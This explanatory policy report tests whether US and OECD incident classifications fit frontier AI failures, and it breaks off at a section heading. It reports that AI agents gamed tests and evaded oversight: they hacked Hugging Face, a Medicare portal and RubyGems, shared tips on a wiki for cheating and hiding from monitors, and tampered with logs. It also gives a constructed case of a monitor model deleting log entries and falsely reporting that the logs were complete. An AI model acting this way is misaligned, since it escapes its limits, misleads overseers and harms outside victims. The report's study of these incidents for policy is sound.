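# Do existing incident severity classifications fit frontier AI failures?

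## How incident classifications work

An incident severity classification is a rule that sorts harmful or dangerous events by how serious they are, either into several levels or by a single threshold. Governments use these rules to decide who must report an incident, who responds to it and how fast. Legislators and agencies in the United States and the European Union wrote most of the current rules for cyberattacks, infrastructure outages and defective products. Advanced AI has since introduced other kinds of failure, such as a model taking harmful actions on other people's computers during a company's own tests, or the theft of the model itself. Whether the older rules fit these failures depends on details of wording, which are easier to follow in an example that doesn't involve AI. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, criminals break into the network, encrypt the patient records and demand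 money for the key.

### What a classification is for

The most familiar purpose of classifying incidents is to require someone to report them. In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, requires organisations in critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power or hospitals, whose failure would seriously harm a country.

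Under the version of the rule it proposed in 2024, CISA expected about 25,000 reports a year from 300,000 to 350,000 companies, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It cannot send a team to every incident. Ranking incidents by severity lets it help a regional hospital that has stopped admitting patients before one that has lost its payroll system. CIRCIA sets a single threshold for reporting, and US agencies rank incidents on a separate numbered scale.

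A classification can also give an authority power to act. Another part of Title 6 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident". According to the legal reference site PolicyRisk, the Secretary may do so when a grave cyberattack has happened or is imminent and the usual resources will probably not be enough. The declaration lets CISA coordinate the response across federal agencies and opens a recovery fund. Congress authorised $20 million a year for the fund until September 2028, and the powers lapse that November under the U.S. Code.

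A rule may do only one of these jobs. A hospital's report does not make the fund available. The Secretary can make a declaration about an imminent attack, which hospitals have no duty to report.

### Six questions about one hospital

An incident classification can be analyzed by asking what counts as an event, how much harm it must cause, how the cause must connect to the harm, whom the rule covers, when the reporting clock starts and who receives the report. CIRCIA covers all of these, but its requirements do not yet bind any hospital. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and that the White House was still reviewing it in November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, though hospitals may do so voluntarily.

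The statute's definition of an event leaves out anything that jeopardizes a system "imminently, but not actually", so a poisoned email that a hospital's filter stops does not qualify. The statute also excludes a break-in that the hospital ordered to test its defences, and a threat to disrupt the network unless the criminals carry it out.

CIRCIA also sets a minimum size for the event, which must cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious impact on the safety of operational systems, or a disruption of business. It lists ransomware among the causes of disruption. CISA has to consider how novel the attackers' methods were, how sensitive the data was and how many people the attack affected when it sets the exact threshold. The loss of all patient records would be large enough, but malware on one receptionist's laptop probably would not. The hospital must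 report any ransom payment, even if the attack itself was too small to count.

CIRCIA's causation standard is broad. It covers a disruption "facilitated through, or caused by" a compromise at the hospital's cloud provider, so the hospital may have to report even if the criminals never touched its own machines. If the hospital diverts an ambulance because its records are gone, and the patient dies on the longer drive, the loss of the records is enough to meet CIRCIA's threshold, whether or not the ransomware caused the death. Under a rule whose threshold is death, whether the incident qualifies depends largely on whether the rule accepts indirect causes.

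The proposed rule covers fewer organisations than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests. According to *DHS Releases Cyber Incident Reporting NPRM*, a notice from the hospital association America's Essential Hospitals, it would cover hospitals with 100 or more beds and "critical access" hospitals, a federal category of small, mostly rural hospitals. A 60-bed hospital in a city would not have to report. The duty to report falls on the organisation that experiences the incident, so a software company whose faulty product let criminals into a hospital's systems would not have to report what happened there.

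The hospital has 72 hours to report, starting when it "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. If the criminals spent six weeks in the network before anyone noticed, those weeks do not count. The hospital must report any ransom payment within 24 hours, and it must keep updating its incident report until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

CISA receives the report and has 24 hours to share the information with the agencies responsible for the sector. An insurer or law firm may file on the hospital's behalf, but the hospital remains responsible for reporting. Other federal agencies also want reports, and the American Hospital Association objected that CISA's proposed requirements were redundant and would burden hospitals during an attack. Under the U.S. Code, a hospital that already sends substantially similar information to another agency within a similar timeframe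 does not have to send it twice, provided the two agencies have an agreement to share it.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

CIRCIA defines events by what happens to computers. For AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed definitions that start from harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

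- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A *serious* incident involves a death or a graver form of one of these harms. Disruption to critical infrastructure has to be "serious and irreversible", so a hospital that loses its systems for three weeks and then restores them from backups might not qualify, because the disruption was arguably reversible. A *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

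An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses. If the system recommends ten times the right dose and the patient falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the error, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A flaw in the system's training that makes such errors likely, though none has happened yet, is a hazard in the everyday sense. Perset and Aranda classify both the near miss and the flaw as hazards.

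*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) classifies near misses as incidents, along with events that did harm, and reserves "hazard" for conditions of the system that precede any event. Under this definition, a law that required hospitals to report "incidents" would cover an error that a pharmacist catches before it does harm. Under the OECD's definition, it would not. Wei and Heim's definition has some merit, since a near miss has a date, a place and witnesses, and can be investigated much like an accident.

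The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes the OECD definition broad. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the ways an AI system can be linked to an incident. The system may be the main cause, a contributing factor, or a safeguard that failed to act. Indirect links include human error, failure to comply with the law, and overreliance or deliberate misuse. If the hospital's attackers had used an AI model to write their ransomware, the attack would count as an AI incident even if the model had worked as designed. Anyone who submits a report under the framework must fill in a severity field, which runs from hazard to disaster. The field ranks cases but does not oblige anyone to report them, and the OECD leaves each country to decide what "serious" means.

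### Harm done or harm possible

The most important choice in a rule is where it sets the threshold between hazard and harm. CIRCIA requires an actual compromise. The US term "significant cyber incident" also requires one, because the U.S. Code builds the term on the same definition of a cyber incident, but its threshold is slightly closer to possible harm. It covers a cyber incident that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines is likely to result in demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or similar interests.

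A single document can contain both kinds of threshold. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, proposes working definitions for two categories of AI incident. An attack on an AI system counts if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A misuse or malfunction counts only if it caused harm. Under these definitions, a malfunction that nearly shuts down a power plant is not an incident, even though a nearly successful attempt to steal a model is.

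Waiting for harm before requiring a report delays warnings. If the hospital's staff remove the intruders before they copy or encrypt anything, CIRCIA would not require the hospital to tell CISA, and the same group may try the same method on another hospital a week later. This delay is tolerable when harms are small and frequent, because each reported case helps prevent others. It is much harder to defend when the first harm may be very large, or when nobody can undo the step that led to it.

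A threshold based on potential harm gives earlier warning but produces many more reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody has shown that cyber or AI incidents follow these ratios. If they did, then on top of the 25,000 reports a year that CISA expects, there would be more than 100,000 near misses at the hospital ratio, or up to 7.5 million at the higher one. Wei and Heim warn that setting the threshold too low can flood the system with reports of doubtful use.

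Assessing potential harm also takes judgement, and the company that has to report usually makes the assessment first. Wei and Heim recount that when US requirements on car safety defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that faults were safety-related, in one case before recalling cars for those same faults. Precise wording can also leave loopholes. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

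Many industries avoid the dilemma by using two reporting channels, a mandatory one for severe harm and a voluntary one for near misses. The model for the voluntary channel is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines, and removes the names of those who report. Only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined a copy of the scheme, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, would be more willing to join one.

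### What the developer can see

AI adds a further difficulty about who can notice what. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models; some laws define the category by the amount of computation used in training. The *weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, with little or no human direction at each step. *Internal use* means that a developer runs a model inside the company, including for tests, whether or not the company ever releases it.

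Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and it gets onto the internet and deletes files on a hospital's server. The developer's logs may show every command the agent sent, but they will not show that the files held the next day's operating schedule, or what happened to the patients on it. The hospital's staff know all of that but have no reason to suspect an AI model, because servers commonly lose files for many other reasons.

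If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may notice an unusual transfer of data out of its network. But the thief can then run the copy on other machines, where the developer has no logs. Any harm may come months later and be caused by someone other than the thief.

Many people use an AI model through another company's product, so the model's developer may not see the harm directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. They expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly spread along the supply chain.

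If the duty to report falls on whoever suffers the harm, as under CIRCIA, a harmed hospital reports a cyber incident and the developer reports nothing. If the duty falls on the developer but harm is the trigger, the developer must report harm it cannot observe, and its deadline runs from when it believes the harm occurred, which it has no grounds to believe. The developer can observe other events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or weights leaving the company's servers, but these nearly always come before the harm. Using them as triggers means requiring reports of potential harm, which produces a very large number of reports.

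## Nine AI failures to classify

Applying each rule to the same nine failures makes the rules easier to compare. Five of the failures are real and involve the American developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other four are invented, because there is little public information about the failures that worry governments most, and because an invented case can specify the details on which a rule depends, such as the day a company found out about the failure.

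### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model used only inside OpenAI, and a smaller part to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software, so it tested them without some of the safeguards its public products have. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

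Between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and copied some private test data to public pages. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials. Neither company reported any physical harm.

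In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack. At OpenAI itself, heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal software service on July 4, and on July 19 agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored passwords and keys. OpenAI says its customers lost no data or service. It treats the July 19 intrusion as separate from the chain of events that reached Hugging Face, so under a rule that counts incidents, these events could count as one or several.

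OpenAI asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents attacked to find the test's answers, but the investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. This correction came five weeks after OpenAI's first account, much longer than most reporting deadlines allow.

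Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the breach on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to the agents, and on July 20 they connected the two events and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended.

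There had been earlier signs. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the same kind of test, but they advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5 responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7, a day before agents got back onto the internet. A reporting clock that starts when a company believes its model has harmed an outsider would have started on July 20, but one that starts when the company should have looked harder could have started weeks earlier.

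It is also unclear whether the breach was a *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot promptly stop or correct it. The agents were on the internet against OpenAI's wishes from July 8, and staff began shutting down the test within six hours of the July 19 alert. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point had it known what they were doing, so the answer depends on whether a developer that is unaware of a problem counts as unable to stop it.

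### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

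*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept its access. By most measures the harm was close to zero, but the agent read files on a government server and wrote to it without authorization. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

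OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email arrived.

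Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported on September 24 that the agent might have compromised three other government systems, and that Albanese had complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure.

Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI took up to 54 to find the breach in its own records and at least 29 more to tell the agency. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can shorten only the second period. To shorten the first, a rule would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do.

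### The small unintended actions

Several other events in 2026 did less damage, or damage that is hard to measure. The earliest involved RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download Ruby code packages. According to the timeline in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026), AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12. RubyGems closed registration to new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. The agents submitted 5 more packages in late May and 83 in June.

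The agents used the packages to collect public information from British local government websites. They also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the agents succeeded, because they had only the packages and none of OpenAI's records. "Small" is therefore a judgement about the known consequences. A member of the RubyGems security team called it a "major malicious attack" while it was happening.

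In May, nobody knew who was behind the packages (The Hacker News, 2026). Kitts and colleagues connected them to OpenAI on September 11, partly because hundreds of them had "oai" in their names. According to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI responded that it had given the agents benign tasks. That may well be true, but it doesn't describe what the agents did. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that the researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role. He argued that OpenAI had either searched its logs and missed the attack, or found the attack and kept quiet.

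OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page. The damage was vandalism of a little-used site that anyone may edit. The behaviour the edits revealed was more serious than this damage, but a threshold based on harm does not account for it.

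OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident in September, only after Reuters reported it. Satter of Reuters writes that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company classed the incident as *misalignment*, an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The European Commission said on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it received the report.

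On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, in ways nobody had intended. Claude had produced 20 incomplete applications for US visas. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

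A false tip takes up a few minutes of a police officer's time, but a model that could send one could send thousands, and a rule that classifies each action separately would not account for their combined effect. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes "a series of events", so the 15,000 wiki edits could count as a single incident. It is less clear that the wiki edits and the RubyGems packages belong to the same incident, even though the same company's agents were responsible for both in the same month.

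### The espionage campaign

In the fourth failure, people directed the model. Anthropic announced on November 13, 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate their losses.

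Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions in each operation. Claude was a commercial product, and the attackers used it through ordinary accounts. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

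Anthropic had records of what Claude did, but a victim that found the break-in by itself would have seen an ordinary cyberattack. Rules written for cyberattacks cover what happened to the victim well, since a foreign government stole data from computers it had no right to enter. They provide much less guidance about the company whose product carried out the attack.

### The psychological harm

Some people have become more deluded, dependent or suicidal during long conversations with chatbots. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, that about 0.07% of its users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

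ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Among 800 million people, many would have had a psychotic or manic episode in any given week even if they had never used a chatbot. The conversations may have helped some of them. OpenAI's figures do not separate these groups, and nobody outside the company has the conversations needed to try.

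The evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his suicide that April, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denied responsibility. More families sued in November. Such cases have a date, a victim and a record of what the model wrote, and the parties dispute whether the model caused the harm.

The pattern across many users is harder to classify than any single death. It has no starting date or location, and it involves a released model that is working normally for nearly everyone. OpenAI could see the pattern only by analysing conversations in bulk, while a family or a doctor sees only individual cases. If the chatbot made 1% of those 560,000 people worse, it would have harmed 5,600 people in one week, more than most disasters injure. No public evidence shows whether the share is above or below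 1%.

### The weight theft

The developer in the constructed failures is a hypothetical large company headquartered in California. It sells its released models in the United States and the EU, and its models and revenue are big enough for every state and EU law on frontier models to cover it.

On March 1, someone outside the company copies the complete weights of its unreleased frontier model. In the company's own tests, the model was better at attacking computer systems than anything on the market. Security staff notice an unusual data transfer on March 4 and establish on March 9 that the copy is complete. The thief, whom nobody has identified, took no customer data, damaged nothing and has made no demand. By the end of March there is no sign that anyone has run the stolen copy, and the company's own copy works as before.

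The harm so far is the loss of a trade secret. The danger is considerable because the company cannot switch off the copy or add safeguards to it.

Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public message board. Llama was far weaker than today's models, and Meta had already given copies to many people. A leading laboratory's weights should be better protected, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the think tank RAND, lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read passwords and keys on its research cluster, not weights, but they had administrator access for hours, and OpenAI has since tightened its controls on access to weights.

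### The internal deception

The same developer uses another unreleased frontier model internally to check its AI agents' logs and flag agents that break company rules. From April 1 to May 13, the model deletes 40 log entries that show agents breaking those rules and reports to staff that the logs are complete. This happens during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke deception. On May 13, an engineer compares the logs with a backup and finds the gaps. The company shuts the model down the same day.

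The 40 violations were minor, and none reached a computer outside the company. No customer has used the model, and nobody has lost money or data or suffered harm to their health. But for six weeks the developer relied on a safeguard that was not working, and it found out only because an engineer happened to check a backup. The developer does not know why the model deleted the entries.

Parts of this have already happened. Greenblatt reports that agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to tamper with logs to make cheating look like honest work, and Forlini adds that one agent often assigned this concealment to others. The agents were trying to mislead an automatic scoring system, though, which is not quite the same as lying to the staff who rely on a safety check. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has closer examples, in case studies of agents that alter records, hide a code change or mislabel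 a transcript.

Misbehaviour may also be getting harder to detect. Developers often catch it by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Nolan reports that when OpenAI evaluated its model Astra, it found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Companies can report only the deception they detect, so under a rule that requires such reports, a company that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that does not.

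### The bioweapon help

The developer's most capable released model spends three weeks in June helping one user plan a biological weapon. The help is correct, specific, and well beyond what the user could have found with a search engine. The developer's monitoring flags the conversations on June 22. Two outside biologists confirm on June 25 that the help was real, and the developer closes the account and calls the police. The user has a written plan but has bought no materials and made nothing. There is no attack, and nobody has been exposed to a pathogen.

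This would be a near miss that could have ended in many deaths. The model's safeguards failed completely, and every other user might be able to exploit the same failure until the developer fixes it.

Developers have treated this possibility as real since at least May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with added protections aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The trial measured only plans, and turning a good plan into a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. However, Claude Opus 4 is now several generations old, and its successors are much more capable.

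How much the model contributed would be a matter of judgement even with the full conversation. The two biologists in the constructed case agree, but real experts might not. A developer with a day or two to decide whether to report would probably have to decide before the experts finished their assessment.

### The AI outage

The last failure involves no attacker and no misbehaving model. The developer sells access to a released model over the internet. Forty hospitals in the United States, all with more than 100 beds, and 20 in Germany use it to sort incoming patients by urgency and to check drug orders. A regional grid operator in the United States uses it to forecast electricity demand and schedule power stations.

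At 6 a.m. Eastern time on October 14, the developer installs a faulty update, and the model begins to return nonsense. The hospitals notice within minutes and stop using it, but they no longer have enough staff to do the work by hand at normal speed. They postpone 900 operations and turn ambulances away. The grid operator cuts power to 40,000 homes for two hours because it cannot rely on its forecast. The developer restores the old version at 5 p.m. Nobody dies or suffers a lasting injury, and every system works normally the next day.

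The harm here is obvious, and the victims are critical infrastructure. The developer caused the outage but doesn't run a hospital or a power station, and each customer sees only its own part of the disruption. It is also unclear whether this is a cyber incident, since nobody broke into anything.

The nearest precedent came from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand, and hospitals postponed operations. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), in JAMA Network Open, found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks the researchers could observe. An AI service that runs on the developer's own servers would be quicker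 to repair, because the developer can restore the old version for everyone at once. But instead of crashing, it can keep running and give wrong answers that look plausible, which hospitals might not notice within minutes.

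## The US severity scale for cyber incidents

The US government ranks cyber incidents on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale accompanies *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, usually called PPD-41, which President Barack Obama issued in July 2016. The scale is meant to determine when federal agencies should respond together, and it does not require companies to report incidents.

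### Presidential Policy Directive 41

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the network, its computers or data, or the infrastructure they control. The definition does not require an attacker, and the directive's opening lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks. The definition is also broader than CIRCIA's, which leaves out events that pose only an imminent danger. Under PPD-41, a cyber incident may also include a vulnerability in an organisation's systems or internal controls that a "threat source" could exploit.

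A cyber incident is *significant* if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to US national security, the economy, foreign relations, public health and safety, civil liberties or public confidence. A group of related incidents can qualify together even if none would alone.

The scale has six levels. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* describe them in roughly these terms:

| Level | Name | Standard |
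|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives |
| 4 | Severe (red) | Likely to have a *significant* impact on national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties, or public health or safety |
| 3 | High (orange) | Likely to have a *demonstrable* impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
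| 2 | Medium (yellow) | May affect one of these interests |
| 1 | Low (green) | Unlikely to affect them |
| 0 | Baseline (blue or white) | Highly unlikely to affect them, or inconsequential |

An incident at level 3 or above counts as significant under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, the 2016 document that puts the directive into practice. The threshold therefore lies between "may" at level 2 and "likely" at level 3. Public confidence is part of the definition of level 3 but not of level 4, so an incident that alarms the public and does no other damage should be rated no higher than level 3 (orange).

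A significant incident can lead to a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that brings the responding agencies together. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee that coordinates cyber policy for the White House. Two or more agencies that regularly sit on the Cyber Response Group can also request one. A coordination group must form if the incident hits a company that the Secretary of Homeland Security has listed as running infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

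The group normally includes the lead agencies for investigation, technical help and intelligence, and it may invite private companies. It has no new powers, because each agency keeps its own authority and staff. Federal responders generally leave it to the victim to notify other companies and the public.

### Whether the directive still applies

PPD-41 still appears to be in force in December 2026, although the White House has planned to revise it. President Donald Trump's 2025 order on infrastructure resilience started a review of federal response policies but left out PPD-41, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. In December 2025, Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported plans to re-examine the policies on US cyber operations and on responses to major foreign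 cyberattacks, PPD-41's main subject.

The strategy came out in March 2026. It mostly stated aims and left specific directives to a later implementation plan, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). The White House does not appear to have published a replacement for PPD-41 since then. It could have revised the directive in secret, since at least one of the other policies under review is classified.

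CISA published a draft, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), and took comments on it until February 14, 2025, according to its web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. CISA does not appear to have issued a final version, so the 2016 plan remains in place.

The organisations that would apply these documents have changed more than the documents have. By March 2026 CISA had lost at least a third of its staff, according to Axios. The national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, left in November during a series of technology outages, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). The same month, CISA gave its staff new guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta,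 2026). The guidance may affect which incidents reach those officials, but it is internal to CISA and cannot replace a presidential directive.

### How CISA scores an incident

PPD-41 came with no method for choosing a level. CISA's method is the National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which combines answers in eight categories into a number from 0 to 100. The OSCE, an intergovernmental security organisation, describes the calculation as a weighted mean. Each category has a weight, *w*, and each possible answer has a score, *s*:

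score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

The result corresponds to one of the coloured levels. According to *machinetag.json*, a file on GitHub that repeats CISA's account of the system, the level determines how urgently CISA acts, what help it can offer without further approval, and whether it recommends alerting senior officials.

CISA has not published the weights it uses, so outsiders cannot calculate the score it would give an incident. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone try the calculation, but its settings are "notional" and differ from the real ones. The formula still shows what kind of incident scores high. If all eight weights were equal and answers scored from 0 for the mildest to 100 for the worst, an incident with the worst answer in one category and the mildest in the other seven would score only 12.5.

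Five of the categories describe what happened on the victim's network:

- *Functional impact* is the effect on services, from none to the loss of a critical service.
- *Information impact* is the kind of data or system that the attackers compromised. The options include personal data, proprietary information and core passwords.
- *Recoverability* runs from a predictable recovery with the victim's own resources to no possible recovery.
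- *Location of observed activity* rises from the outer edge of a business network to the safety systems of an industrial site.
- *Observed activity* is the stage the attack has reached, on a framework from the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

CISA's analysts fill in the other three categories themselves. *Actor characterization* is the type of attacker, *cross-sector dependency* is a weighting based on federal analysis of the links between sectors, and *potential impact* is the national effect if the victim lost all service.

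### Scoring the Hugging Face breach

Without the weights, the Hugging Face breach can only have a qualitative score. Most of the answers below rest on at least one assumption.

| Category | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Significant impact to critical services | CISA's own example is a compromised administrator account. *Assumption:* the servers matter as much to Hugging Face as email does to an agency. |
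| Information impact | Core credential compromise | The agents collected passwords and keys for databases and cloud accounts. *Assumption:* these left Hugging Face's network. |
| Recoverability | Supplemented (predictable, with extra resources) | Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. *Assumption:* it needed extra resources to do so. |
| Location | Level 3 of 7, business network management | The agents had administrator-level access. *Assumption:* the servers are comparable to an ordinary company's management systems. |
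| Observed activity | The last stage, an effect on the victim | The agents downloaded private code. |
| Actor characterization | Unclear | *Assumption:* a middling rating. |
| Cross-sector dependency | Low | *Assumption:* few essential services would stop without Hugging Face. |
| Potential impact | Low to moderate | *Assumption:* losing Hugging Face would mainly disrupt software and AI development. |

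These answers suggest level 2. The agents got far into the network, which raises the score, but the country could manage without Hugging Face for a while, which lowers it. Level 3 is defensible too, because an official could reasonably conclude that the breach had damaged public confidence.

Recoverability is the least certain of the technical answers. CISA's example of an unrecoverable incident is one in which attackers steal sensitive data and post it publicly. The agents copied some private test data to public pages. If that data counts as sensitive, the breach gets the worst recoverability rating, even though Hugging Face repaired its systems.

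The score also depends on which company is the victim. For the July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster, the potential impact would be the effect of losing OpenAI's services, which many more people and businesses rely on. The intrusion that did less harm to outsiders could therefore score higher, even though the same agents carried out both.

### Rating an attacker that nobody instructed

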